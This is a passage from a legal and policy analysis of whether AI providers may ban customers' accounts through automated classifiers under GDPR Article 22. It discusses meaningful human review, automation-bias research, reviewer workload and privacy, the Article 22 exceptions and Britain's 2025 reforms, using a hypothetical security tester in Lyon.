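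It is harder to decide how much of the account the reviewer should read. The flagged conversations may contain only requests for exploit code, while the tester mentioned her client's permission elsewhere in the account. The 2018 guidelines call for "all the relevant data", which favours reading the whole account. But the account may also contain questions about her health, and the GDPR requires companies to use no more personal data than they need. The EDPS suggests masking sensitive data that the reviewer doesn't need.

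A reasonable compromise would be to let the reviewer search the rest of the account for anything about authorisation, or to ask the tester before banning her. The AP does not recommend asking everyone for more information, because the request can itself be unpleasant. But for a customer who may lose her livelihood, one email asking for proof of her client's permission would be much less unpleasant than a ban.

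### Reading an AI-written summary

An active account can contain hundreds of conversations, so a provider has good reason to give its reviewers a model-written summary. This arrangement is the hardest to judge. The AP's draft deals mostly with scores and labels. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that organisations in the consultation asked how to handle other outputs, including text.

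There are reasonable arguments for using summaries. Judges and managers often decide from files that somebody else prepared, but the decision is still theirs. A reviewer who reads two clear pages may understand the case better than one who skims 300 pages of code. A summary also contains reasons that the reviewer can dispute, unlike a bare score.

But the clerk who summarises a file for a judge isn't normally also the prosecutor. If the model that labelled the tester's conversations as cyber abuse also writes the summary, any misunderstanding behind the label is likely to reappear in the summary, where it will look like evidence. A second model helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. The AP asks organisations whether their reviewers have more information than the algorithm. A reviewer who gets only the summary has much less, because the model processed every message and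 selected what went into the summary.

The reviewer can catch some errors by checking the originals. If the summary attributes a sentence to the tester that she never wrote, a search will show that it isn't there. If the summary says she was trying to break into a shop's payment system, the reviewer can read the passage and find that she was testing it. But if the summary omits her message about the client's permission, nothing in the summary will reveal the omission. Good writing can make this worse. The EDPS warns that a coherent explanation may give people false confidence in a flawed system.

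If a reviewer approves a ban after reading only a model's summary of the user's conversations, the ban will probably count as solely automated. The reasoning in SCHUFA supports this, because the reviewer would be drawing strongly on the model's assessment. The risk is greatest if the summary ends with a recommendation and the reviewer can't open the conversations. The EDPS recommends that organisations presume a decision is automated wherever people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, but it offers this as good practice, not as an interpretation of Article 22.

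Respondents to the Dutch consultation said that meaningful intervention becomes impossible when an algorithm relies on incomprehensible data and processes, PPC Land reports. A model's reasons for flagging an account may be obscure, but the conversations are mostly text and code that a competent person can read, so providers have less excuse than many other users of AI for not showing reviewers the evidence.

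The arrangement becomes much stronger if the reviewer uses the summary as an index. Each statement could link to its source message, and the reviewer would have to open the important messages before deciding. The summary could omit any recommendation, and a separate model could search the account only for material in the customer's favour, such as a mention of a client or a contract. The reviewer would still depend on software to find these messages, so the provider should regularly compare summaries with the full contents of accounts. This review would probably count as meaningful human involvement, because the reviewer would have read the messages the ban depends on.

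### Human oversight under the AI Act

A provider might follow the human oversight rules in the EU's AI Act in the hope of also satisfying Article 22. These rules apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 14, the developer of such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and must enable them to remain aware of automation bias, or excessive trust in its output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as education, credit scoring and asylum, but not the enforcement of an AI service's usage rules, so most providers would be following these articles voluntarily.

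Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that a decision can still count as automated under Article 22 when a company complies with these articles. They read SCHUFA to mean that an earlier automated result can be decisive even if a person can decide otherwise. The AI Act's duties concern how companies design a system and organise its use. Even if a provider installs an override button, appoints qualified reviewers and warns them about automation bias, the reviewers might still approve nearly every ban because the model recommended it.

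The EDPB and the EDPS were more optimistic in their 2021 joint opinion on the proposed Act. Laux and Ruschemeier report that the two bodies said qualified human oversight could ensure respect for the right in Article 22. This conflicts less with Laux and Ruschemeier's argument than it seems to, because oversight that works in practice can take a decision out of Article 22, but having the required buttons and training does not prove that it works. The opinion also predates SCHUFA by more than two years. In its 2026 checklist, the EDPS notes that the AI Act and the data protection rules for EU institutions provide for human intervention in different contexts.

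Laux and Ruschemeier have the better legal argument, but the AI Act can still help a provider show that its reviewers are competent. The AP makes similarly limited use of Article 14, citing it to explain that human involvement is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. However, the Act doesn't provide a precise standard. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, criticises both laws for neglecting the quality of human oversight.

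### Records that could prove a real review

Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a person really made a decision. This is a problem for the tester, but it can also be one for the provider. The Ghent court treated Meta's sanctions as automated wherever Meta couldn't document a human decision. The provider therefore needs a record of the human decision behind each ban, since good statistics about its reviewers don't show that anyone looked at the tester's case.

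The ICO recommends keeping a record of how the person was involved in the decision. A useful record would include the reviewer's identity, the time of the decision, the messages the reviewer opened, the software's recommendation and a few sentences of reasons. The time would show whether the review came before the ban. The reasons would be most convincing if they mentioned something not in the label or the summary, because the reviewer could have found it only by reading the messages.

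Providers can also calculate the override rate, which is how often reviewers reject the software's recommendation. The ICO warned in 2019 that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). Routine agreement alone doesn't show that reviewers failed to assess the outputs, since they should usually agree with an accurate classifier. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says that such a figure may reflect trust in the tool but also raises questions about whether the officers' judgment was independent.

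The override rate is more informative if the provider compares it with appeal results. If reviewers reject one proposed ban in a thousand, but the appeals team reverses one in ten contested bans, the reviewers are probably missing something. Some difference is normal, because wrongly banned customers have more reason to appeal and can supply new evidence.

The EDPS's checklist includes measuring reviewers' average reaction time, but an average mixes easy and difficult cases. Forty seconds may be plenty for an account that sent thousands of identical scam messages, but far too little for the tester's code. Comparing the time spent on each case with the amount of material in it is more useful. Even a long review time proves little by itself, because it can include breaks.

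The best evidence that human review is meaningful comes from cases in which the provider already knows the right answer. The AP suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation introduces misleading data or outputs and checks whether reviewers notice. The EDPS notes that airport security uses a similar method, inserting fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals. An AI provider could create a fictional account for an honest security tester, leave her client's permission out of the summary and check whether the reviewer finds it in the conversations. Because the account is fictional, a failed test doesn't get a real customer banned.

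The provider would need a fair number of these tests. If its reviewers caught all of 20 planted errors, they could still be missing up to about one error in seven, at the usual 95% confidence level. If they caught all of 100, that upper limit would fall to about 3%. Because the provider designs the tests and keeps the logs, an independent audit, which is also on the EDPS's checklist, would make the results more credible.

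Keeping records can also make reviewers more timid. The Polish advisers knew that the system recorded their corrections, and the AP warns that monitoring may discourage reviewers from questioning an algorithm. A provider can reduce this effect by requiring reviewers to justify approving a ban as fully as rejecting one, so that agreeing with the software takes as much work as disagreeing.

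## Can human reviewers correct the machine at this scale?

A provider can keep excellent records of its human reviews and still ban the wrong people. Under Article 22, it matters whether the reviewer could have reached a different result, but a wrongly banned customer also needs the reviewer to notice the mistake. In experiments, people notice some kinds of machine error far more often than others, and how often they do depends heavily on how the software presents its verdict. Reviewing every ban would also take hundreds of employees, who would have to read a great many private conversations.

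### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. Psychologists have long studied it in aviation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 experiment in which people flying with an automated aid followed recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less because they had the aid.

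The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how automation bias leads people to act on a system's bad advice and to overlook problems it fails to flag. A reviewer checking an account for misuse can make both mistakes at once, by approving a mistaken ban that a model recommended and missing whatever its summary left out. According to the same report, how strong the bias is depends on the task, the interface and how far people have to answer for their decisions.

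People also ignore machines' advice, sometimes with better results. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research on American courts in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and some judges did better than the algorithm. But sentencing data suggest that racial bias may explain some departures from the algorithm's recommendations. A reviewer who often overrules the software is clearly thinking independently, but may still be wrong.

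### Reviewers who see a wrong verdict

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, ran the experiment closest to content moderation. They recruited 450 people in Germany through a crowdwork site and showed each a feed of 12 social media posts, two of them illegal under German criminal law. Participants had to report the illegal posts and choose the legal provision that applied. One group of 150 saw a single provision suggested by an AI, with a short rationale. Another 150 saw AI-generated arguments for and against several provisions, and the rest worked without AI. In both AI groups, the researchers made the AI wrong about one of the two illegal posts.

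When the AI was wrong, 46% of the people who saw a single verdict chose the right provision, compared with 74% of those who saw arguments on both sides. When the AI was right, people who saw a single verdict did slightly better, at 86.7% against 82.0%, but that gap could be due to chance. Taken at face value, these figures mean that showing both sides produces more correct answers overall only if the AI is wrong in more than about one case in seven. A good misuse classifier may well be wrong less often. But a provider that mainly wants to avoid banning innocent customers should care most about the cases where the AI is wrong, and people who saw both sides did much better in those cases.

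Participants resisted the AI's mistakes fairly well when it suggested a provision unrelated to the post, and least well when it suggested a closely related one. Labelling exploit code written with permission as "cyber abuse" is a similarly plausible mistake.

The participants were not professional moderators, and they classified posts rather than closing accounts. Classifying posts better didn't make them more lenient. When the AI suggested an overly broad provision, most people in both groups still chose a severe measure such as removal.

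In a second experiment, reported in *ComplLLM* (2026), 232 crowdworkers each judged whether 28 conversations with chatbots were toxic. They always saw a recommendation from one demographic group of human raters. With only that recommendation, they were right 49.8% of the time. Adding a strong model's prediction made no real difference, with 48.2% right. They reached 60.9% when a model instead gave them short notes on relevant features that the recommendation did not reflect.

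For misuse review, this suggests that a second model should point to evidence ("the customer twice mentions a client's written permission") and leave out its own verdict. But the experiment only weakly supports relying on such reviewers, because even the best-informed participants misjudged about four in ten conversations. People also disagree about what is toxic, so some of those errors may be differences of opinion.

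Some providers send human reviewers only the cases that are difficult for the software, as Microsoft may do when its automated review falls short of a confidence threshold. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test on 122 such items, although they were not decisions about customers' accounts. The AI was wrong on 76 of them. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where its first choice was right. Where its first choice was wrong, and reviewers most needed help, their accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

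### Which errors people catch

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 American crowdworkers to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Participants caught 82% of the planted errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those with a figure from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for which emissions count.

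A wrong ban for cyber abuse looks more like the last kind of error. The reviewer can see that the tester asked for exploit code, and the quotation is accurate. The error is in how the provider's rules were applied to the request. But the comparison between error types is rough because the scored part of the task contained only four wrong suggestions, so a low figure may reflect one difficult table.

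Beck and colleagues also tested some remedies. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. When participants had to supply the correct figure each time they rejected the AI's answer, they rejected fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. People who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than enthusiasts. A provider could consider this when choosing reviewers, but the finding is a correlation and doesn't show that teaching scepticism would help.

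Professionals may do better than crowdworkers. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), 25 experienced Snapchat moderators labelled 2,400 posts, and structured explanations made them faster. But their speed doesn't show whether they catch wrong explanations. None of these experiments tested trained employees reviewing the accounts of an AI provider's customers, so a provider would have to run its own test.

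### Recruiters and bankers who overruled the AI

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, ran the largest European experiment on professionals, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

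About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third received grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic, discriminatory one. They slightly favoured women without AI, showed no such preference with the fair AI, and discriminated against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants.

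Yet the professionals didn't follow either AI closely. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that they observed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The two findings are compatible because an AI that changes only a few decisions can still push them all in the same direction, while people who depart from its advice follow their own preferences. Participants in a University of Washington experiment imitated the AI more, and their choices of job candidates mirrored its biased advice, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

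Making overseers aware of automation bias, as the AI Act requires, may not be enough, because these professionals had been warned about the AI's specific flaw and still didn't neutralise it. The experiment can't show how they would have handled a full case file, since they saw only six characteristics of each applicant and couldn't ask questions. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Misuse reviewers also lack that feedback if they never learn the results of appeals.

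*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary by the Commission's EU Policy Lab, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

### The work in 63,000 bans a day

Anthropic banned roughly 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026. Reviewing each ban for five minutes would take about 5,250 hours a day, or about 656 eight-hour shifts. Reviewing only the appeals, about 2,200 a day, would take about 23 shifts at the same pace.

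Five minutes per account is an assumption. Many of the bans are probably for spam or an unsupported location, which a person could confirm in seconds, but reading the Lyon tester's code could take half an hour. Participants in the German experiment typically needed three to four minutes for a single post even when the AI was right, so five minutes looks short for an account with dozens of conversations.

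The table shows how the work changes with the time per case. The 36-second column corresponds to 100 items an hour, the pace that *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) assumes for reviewing tweets. The middle row shows the work if one ban in ten depends on what someone wrote to the model. Anthropic doesn't publish the real share.

| Cases a person reviews | Cases a day | Shifts a day at 36 seconds | At 5 minutes | At 30 minutes |
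|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every ban | 63,000 | 79 | 656 | 3,940 |
| One ban in ten | 6,300 | 8 | 66 | 394 |
| Appeals only | 2,200 | 3 | 23 | 137 |

At $20 an hour, the wage Tonneau and colleagues assume for English-language moderators, 5,250 hours of review a day would cost about $38 million a year, or around 4% of the Uber fine. The actual cost would be higher, because people who can judge exploit code earn much more and the estimate leaves out training and management. Even so, a large provider couldn't easily argue that human review is unaffordable.

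Hiring competent people in time would be harder. Reviewing Anthropic's bans from the second half of 2025 at five minutes each would have taken about 82 shifts a day. Six months later, the same policy would have required eight times as many. A provider that falls behind has to let suspected abusers continue, keep customers suspended while they wait, or rush its reviewers, who are then likely to rely on the AI's verdict.

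One person can sometimes review many accounts at once. If a script opened 5,000 accounts in an hour with the same payment card, an employee can examine the evidence that connects them and close them together. This works only if the shared evidence is enough to decide about each account. If the card details were stolen from a genuine customer, her account would be closed with the rest, and nobody would have looked at it separately.

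Tonneau and colleagues asked how much harm human reviewers could prevent. They had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022 and then simulated a moderation system. The AI models they tested, which included OpenAI's GPT-5.1, could not reliably separate hate speech from language that was merely offensive. The specialised classifiers still ranked hateful tweets well, placing about half of them in the top 3.2% of scores. If as many moderators as Twitter later reported had worked down that ranking, they would have prevented only 24.5% of users' exposure to hate.

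Tonneau and colleagues recommend that AI choose what people review and that people make the decisions. Their argument for human decisions is good where the AI ranks content usefully but judges it poorly. It is weaker for misuse review, because newer models may classify much better than the ones they tested. Their simulation also doesn't measure how reviewers react to a wrong score. The three people labelling each tweet agreed only moderately about what was hateful, even without seeing any AI verdict.

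### Reviewers can add mistakes too

Suppose 1% of the 63,000 daily bans are wrong, which is 630 people. If reviewers catch 31% of those errors, the share Beck and colleagues found for errors of understanding, they save about 195 people and miss 435. If they also mistakenly clear 2% of the customers who did break the rules, about 1,250 abusers keep their accounts, and the total number of errors rises.

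Whether the review is worthwhile also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Letting a spammer continue for another day does little harm, since the classifier will probably flag the account again, but banning the tester can lose her a client. With someone building malware, wrongly allowing the account may do more harm than wrongly banning it. A provider should therefore judge its reviewers by the harm they prevent and cause in each category of misuse, rather than by a single accuracy figure.

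### What a human reviewer is for

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that lawmakers have relied on human oversight without checking whether it works. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents, including the GDPR, and found that they depend on people doing things that most of the research suggests people can't do reliably. His more serious charge is that a rule requiring human oversight makes an algorithm look safe, so governments can adopt a flawed system and, when it goes wrong, blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

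Green would still allow human review, but he proposes "institutional oversight" of it. An agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then get public approval. He writes about governments but notes that much of his analysis applies elsewhere. A private provider has no electorate to approve its classifier, but it could test its reviewers before relying on them and show the results to its supervisory authority.

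The best reply to Green is that the quality of the review depends on what information the reviewer has. A reviewer who sees the same few facts as the algorithm has little chance of improving on it, but one who can read the tester's contract with the shop has information the classifier lacked. The experiments support Green's criticism of reviewers who see only a verdict, but they provide less evidence about reviewers who can question the customer.

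In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq considers four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision and finds that none justifies it. The grounds are accuracy, a person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the need for individual and reasoned treatment, and wider effects on society. He instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, scores are calibrated if they match actual rates, so that about 90% of the accounts scored 0.9 for breaking the rules did break them. Huq's standard also takes account of due process, privacy and equality.

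This would improve many systems, but calibration alone would leave the tester without a remedy if she belonged to the other 10%. Huq also confines his argument to decisions by the state, and he would not let machines make ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments. Whether an account sent 10,000 identical messages is a question of fact, but deciding whether a violent story is fiction or a threat can require that kind of judgment.

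Huq is also sceptical of individual appeals. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives his example of wealthy parents who challenge correct grades and persuade fallible officials to raise them, which increases the total number of errors. Determined scammers could likewise appeal more often than honest customers who move to a competitor. Huq proposes reviewing how well the whole system performs, which is close to Green's proposal.

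Part of the disagreement is about what a reviewer is supposed to do. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, three American legal scholars, argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person can have several jobs in an automated system, including correcting errors, justifying decisions, taking responsibility for them, protecting the dignity of the people affected, and slowing the process down. Lawmakers often require a human without specifying the job, and a person equipped for one job may be useless at another. An employee who can only delay a mass ban until the next morning might stop a faulty software update from closing thousands of accounts, even if she couldn't judge the tester's code.

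Some defenders of human oversight value it for reasons other than accuracy. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, connects human oversight with fairness in the sense of accountability and empathy. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to weigh, and that automated decisions rely too much on what can be counted. They accept that people often review algorithmic output badly, so they don't treat human sign-off as a solution.

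The argument from dignity is strongest when the customer can speak to the person deciding. The tester might reasonably want someone to read her explanation and answer it, even if software would reach the right result slightly more often. An employee who spends 36 seconds on her account and never hears from her does neither. Dignity is therefore a better reason for a real hearing, before or soon after the ban, than for a quick human check of every case.

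### A stranger reads the conversation

Human review reduces the privacy of the customers it protects. Before a reviewer opens an account, perhaps only software has processed what the customer typed. Afterwards, an employee or contractor may know about her illness, her divorce or her employer's plans. Many people would mind this more than analysis by software, because a person can recognise them, remember what they wrote and repeat it.

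Much of this burden falls on innocent customers. Because misuse is rare, even a fairly accurate classifier can flag ten innocent conversations for each real case, and employees who check every flag read all ten. The tester's account also contains other people's secrets, including weaknesses that the online shop hasn't yet fixed. She may have promised the shop not to show anyone.

Microsoft's business customers who switch off human review accept a greater risk of a wrong decision in return for privacy. An individual customer may prefer the opposite, since she could lose her livelihood if nobody reads the conversations that would show she did nothing wrong. Neither preference is unreasonable, and a provider can ask a customer who appeals which she prefers. Someone who requests a human review expects a person to read the relevant messages, but may not expect the reviewer to read the rest of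 the account.

A provider can make the review before a ban less intrusive by showing the reviewer the flagged messages first and requiring the reviewer to record a reason for opening others. It can also hide names and payment details, keep the review team small and log what each member opens. But hiding details can remove the evidence that would clear the customer. If the software hides the name of the tester's client, the reviewer can't check that the shop in her contract is the shop whose system she was testing.

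### Every ban, the serious ones, or only appeals

Reviewing every ban before it takes effect gives every affected customer a chance of correction, including people who would never appeal. It also exposes the most conversations to reviewers, who would spend most of their time on accounts that nobody wants back. If 1% of bans were wrong and reviewers caught every error, they would still examine an average of 100 accounts to find one, which would take a reviewer about one shift at five minutes per account.

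Reviewing appeals is far more productive. Roughly one in nine appeals to Anthropic succeeded in early 2026. At five minutes per appeal, reviewers would make one correction for every 47 minutes of work. Customers who appeal have also asked for a review and can supply facts that the software lacked. But appeals correct errors only after the harm has occurred, and they don't help customers who don't appeal.

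Reviewing only severe sanctions is a middle option, but if "severe" includes every permanent ban, most of the 63,000 cases would still need review. A better test is whether the ban depends on interpreting what a person wrote. An employee should read the conversations before the provider permanently bans someone for cyber abuse or threats. Software can close obvious batches of fake accounts, as long as a real customer caught among them can quickly reach a person. The law may still require a justification for those automated bans, but human review would add little to their accuracy.

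Under all three arrangements, the provider doesn't learn of mistakes that nobody contests or notices. It could estimate how common these mistakes are by having its best reviewers examine a random sample of bans without first seeing the AI's verdict. At 30 minutes each, 1,000 bans would take about 63 shifts. If Anthropic's wrong bans in early 2026 were close to the 42,000 it reversed, such a sample should contain about four wrong bans. If bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as appealed ones, it should contain about 106. The two results would be hard to confuse, even though the reviewers would miss some errors because they wouldn't have heard from the customers.

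## When may a provider let the machine decide alone?

If a provider's software issues a serious ban without human review, the provider must justify it under one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) of the GDPR: contractual necessity, authorisation by law or explicit consent. Britain abolished this requirement for most data in February 2026, and EU lawmakers are negotiating whether to loosen it.

### Necessary for the contract

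Article 22(2)(a) allows an automated decision that "is necessary for entering into, or performance of, a contract" between the customer and the company. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on how strictly to read "necessary" here, but it has read the same word strictly in Article 6(1)(b), which lets companies process the data they need for a contract. In *Meta Platforms*, it required the company to show that it could not achieve the main purpose of the contract without the processing, and that no workable, less intrusive alternative existed. A mention of the processing in the contract is not enough, nor is its usefulness to the company.

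The Court applied this test in *Mousse* (2025), a case about a French railway company that made online customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame". The company said it needed the title to address its customers properly. The Court answered that the company could sell the same tickets using a neutral greeting. If the Court reads Article 22 in the same way, an AI provider will have to explain why a person could not have decided on the ban.

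It is also debatable whether closing an account counts as "performance" of a contract, since it ends the contract. A provider can reply that it promised all its customers a safe service and can't deliver one without removing abusers. The EDPB was sceptical of a similar argument in its 2019 guidelines on Article 6(1)(b), where it thought that monitoring and profiling customers to prevent fraud would probably go beyond what a contract with them objectively requires. The Ghent court, however, accepted the contract exception for Meta's shadow ban, although Meta lost because it had omitted the safeguards.

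The provider's main argument will probably be that nobody can keep a service with millions of users safe without automated bans. The regulators gave this some support in their 2018 guidelines on Article 22, where they accepted that the quantity of data can make routine human involvement impractical. Their example is an employer who receives tens of thousands of job applications and uses software to reject the irrelevant ones. But they also said that automation is not necessary if other effective and less intrusive means exist.

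Whether the argument works depends on what the provider automates. Only software can screen every conversation, but screening alone usually doesn't affect the customer enough to need an exception. Automatic suspension may also be necessary to stop an attack in progress, because someone sending phishing messages overnight can do a lot of damage before an employee opens the case.

It is a much weaker reason for an automatic permanent ban. Once the provider has suspended the account, the customer can't use it to do more harm, so an employee can take a day to decide whether to close it. A court is also unlikely to accept the cost of this review as a reason to skip it, since a company of Anthropic's size could afford it.

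The necessity argument is stronger for fake accounts opened in bulk. If a script opens 50,000 accounts overnight, there may be no conversations to read, and the case resembles that of the employer with a pile of applications. A provider should therefore claim necessity separately for each type of ban, because a court that accepts the claim for spam may reject it for a ban based on a disputed reading of someone's code.

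Providers have a better argument about privacy. The legal test is whether a less intrusive alternative exists, and many customers would find it more intrusive for an employee to read their conversations than for software to analyse them. This could justify automated bans where a reviewer would have to read a lot of private material. The argument is weaker if the reviewer needs only the few messages the classifier flagged, or if the provider could ask customers whether they want human review.

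The exception also requires a contract with the person affected. If a security firm buys access for its staff, the contract is normally between the firm and the provider, so the provider may be unable to use this exception when its software blocks an employee. The same problem arises with the users of an app that a developer built on the provider's model.

### Authorised by law

Article 22(2)(b) covers automated decisions authorised by an EU or national law that applies to the company and contains suitable safeguards. The GDPR's preamble explains the law's purpose in numbered paragraphs called recitals. Recital 71 seems at first to give AI providers this authorisation, because it mentions automated decisions "to ensure the security and reliability of a service provided by the controller", alongside the prevention of fraud and tax evasion.

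But the same sentence applies only "where expressly authorised by Union or Member State law". It gives examples of what lawmakers may authorise, but they still have to pass the law. Even without those words, a recital could not create an exception by itself. In *Nilsson* (1998), the Court of Justice held that the preamble to an EU law has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions. Courts do use recitals to interpret unclear provisions, as the Court did in *SCHUFA* when it decided what "decision" means.

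Existing laws offer providers little help. The DSA is written on the assumption that companies moderate content with software, and it requires them to disclose this, but neither it nor Article 55 of the AI Act expressly authorises them to close accounts without human involvement. The French data protection act uses this exception for decisions by public administrations. Ireland's act allows an automated decision if another enactment authorises or requires it, so a provider in Dublin would still need such an enactment.

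Lawmakers could write a suitable law, for example one that lets providers automatically suspend an account for 72 hours on strong signs of work on a biological weapon and requires an employee to review the case within that time. In SCHUFA, the Court held that national laws of this kind must comply with the GDPR's general principles and its rules on legal grounds. They also may not settle in advance, for every case, whether the company's interests outweigh the individual's.

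### Explicit consent

A customer who accepts terms of service that mention automated enforcement has not thereby given explicit consent under Article 22(2)(c) of the GDPR. Article 7 requires companies to keep a request for consent clearly distinguishable from other matters in the same document. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent add that people can't consent with the same click they use to accept a contract. Explicit consent also requires an express statement.

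A provider could add a separate box with the words "I agree that software alone may close my account". This would fix the form of the consent, but if the provider turned away everyone who did not tick the box, regulators would probably conclude that customers had not consented freely. Customers also have to be able to withdraw consent without suffering for it.

Consent is more useful for automated decisions that the customer wants. After suspending the Lyon tester, the provider might offer her an automated second check within a minute or a review by an employee within two days. Choosing the automated check would be a real choice if she could still ask for the employee's review afterwards. A provider could use consent in the same way for applications to a vetted-access programme.

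### What the provider owes the customer afterwards

Under Article 22(3), a provider that relies on contract or consent must let the customer obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If the provider relies on a law, that law must contain the safeguards. The customer can ask for human intervention without first showing that the ban was a mistake.

The person who intervenes needs the authority and information to reverse the ban, much like a reviewer who acts before it. A second model that rejects appeals does not meet this requirement, however thoroughly it analyses them. A text box for the customer's explanation does not meet it either if no employee reads the explanation. Under Article 12, the provider must respond without undue delay and normally within a month. A response after a month would come too late for the tester, who has four days, so she would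 have to argue that taking longer than four days was undue delay in her case.

Recital 71 adds that companies should minimise errors, prevent discrimination and not take such decisions about children. The 2018 guidelines advised companies not to rely on the exceptions to justify such decisions about children unless they had to, but did not treat this part of the recital as an absolute prohibition. A provider that accepts teenage customers therefore has another reason to have an employee review any decision to ban them.

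A good appeals process doesn't make an automated decision lawful if no exception in Article 22 covers it. If a permanent ban did not have to be automated, the provider has broken Article 22 even if an employee reopens the account the next morning. The quick correction would reduce the harm, and a regulator could take it into account when setting a fine.

### When the ban depends on health or politics

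Article 22(4) adds a restriction for special category data. An automated decision may be based on such data only if the person has explicitly consented or the processing is necessary for a substantial public interest under EU or national law. In both cases, the company needs suitable safeguards. The other exceptions in Article 9, such as the one for data the person has manifestly made public, are not enough.

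Article 22(4) applies only if a decision is "based on" sensitive data, such as health data. The Lyon tester's account contains questions about her health, but the provider banned her for code that exploits security weaknesses. If the health questions played no part in that decision, Article 22(4) does not apply. It clearly would apply if a classifier labelled a man suicidal because of his messages and the software locked his account for that reason.

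Political violence is harder to classify. Suppose a student asks a chatbot about a militant group's ideology, and a classifier for violent extremism flags her as a sympathiser. The provider could argue, as Meta did successfully in Ghent, that it acted on a breach of its rules and not on her opinions. That argument works well for an explicit threat, but less well if the software inferred her beliefs. In *OT* (2022), a case about officials' published declarations of interests, the Court of Justice held that data count as sensitive even if they reveal sensitive information only indirectly, as a spouse's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation.

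It can also be hard to tell what a language model based its verdict on. A model that reads a whole conversation may rate someone as more dangerous for mentioning a psychiatric diagnosis, even if its written explanation refers only to malware. The provider can test for this by removing the diagnosis from a copy of the conversation and running the classifier again. If the verdict changes often in such tests, the provider can't safely claim that health data don't affect the verdicts. For self-harm and extremism, it is simpler to let an employee decide.

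### The exceptions applied in Lyon

Suppose a court finds that software alone closed the tester's account and that the closure seriously affected her. Because no law authorised the provider to do this and she consented only to the terms of service, the provider would have to rely on the contract.

The provider could defend a short automatic suspension, because the classifier had flagged several requests for exploit code and a real attacker might have used the code within hours. But it closed the account permanently when a suspension would have stopped the danger just as well. During the suspension, an employee could have asked the tester to show her client's permission and decided the same day. The permanent closure probably fails the Court's strict reading of "necessary".

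Even if a judge accepted that the closure was necessary, the tester would be entitled to have a person consider the contract she attached to her appeal. The provider would lose on this point if only software read the contract, or if the employee who read it could not reopen the account.

The result could be different for someone who ran 3,000 accounts to send scam messages. The provider would have a much better argument that it had to close them automatically, but it would still have to give that person a human review on request.

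### Britain's move to a general permission

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which became law on 19 June 2025, replaced Article 22 of the British version with four new articles. They took effect on 5 February 2026.

| Article | Content |
|---|---|
| 22A | Defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and a significant decision as one with a legal or similarly significant effect |
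| 22B | Keeps a prohibition, with exceptions, for significant automated decisions that use special category data |
| 22C | Requires companies to inform people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the decision |
| 22D | Lets the government specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement or a similarly significant effect, and add safeguards |

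A provider that bans a tester in Leeds for cyber abuse no longer has to show that the automated decision was necessary for the contract. It needs an ordinary legal ground for using her data, such as legitimate interests, and must provide the safeguards in Article 22C. If the decision relied on a self-harm classifier, the provider would still need her explicit consent, or a substantial public interest combined with either contractual necessity or a law that requires or authorises the decision.

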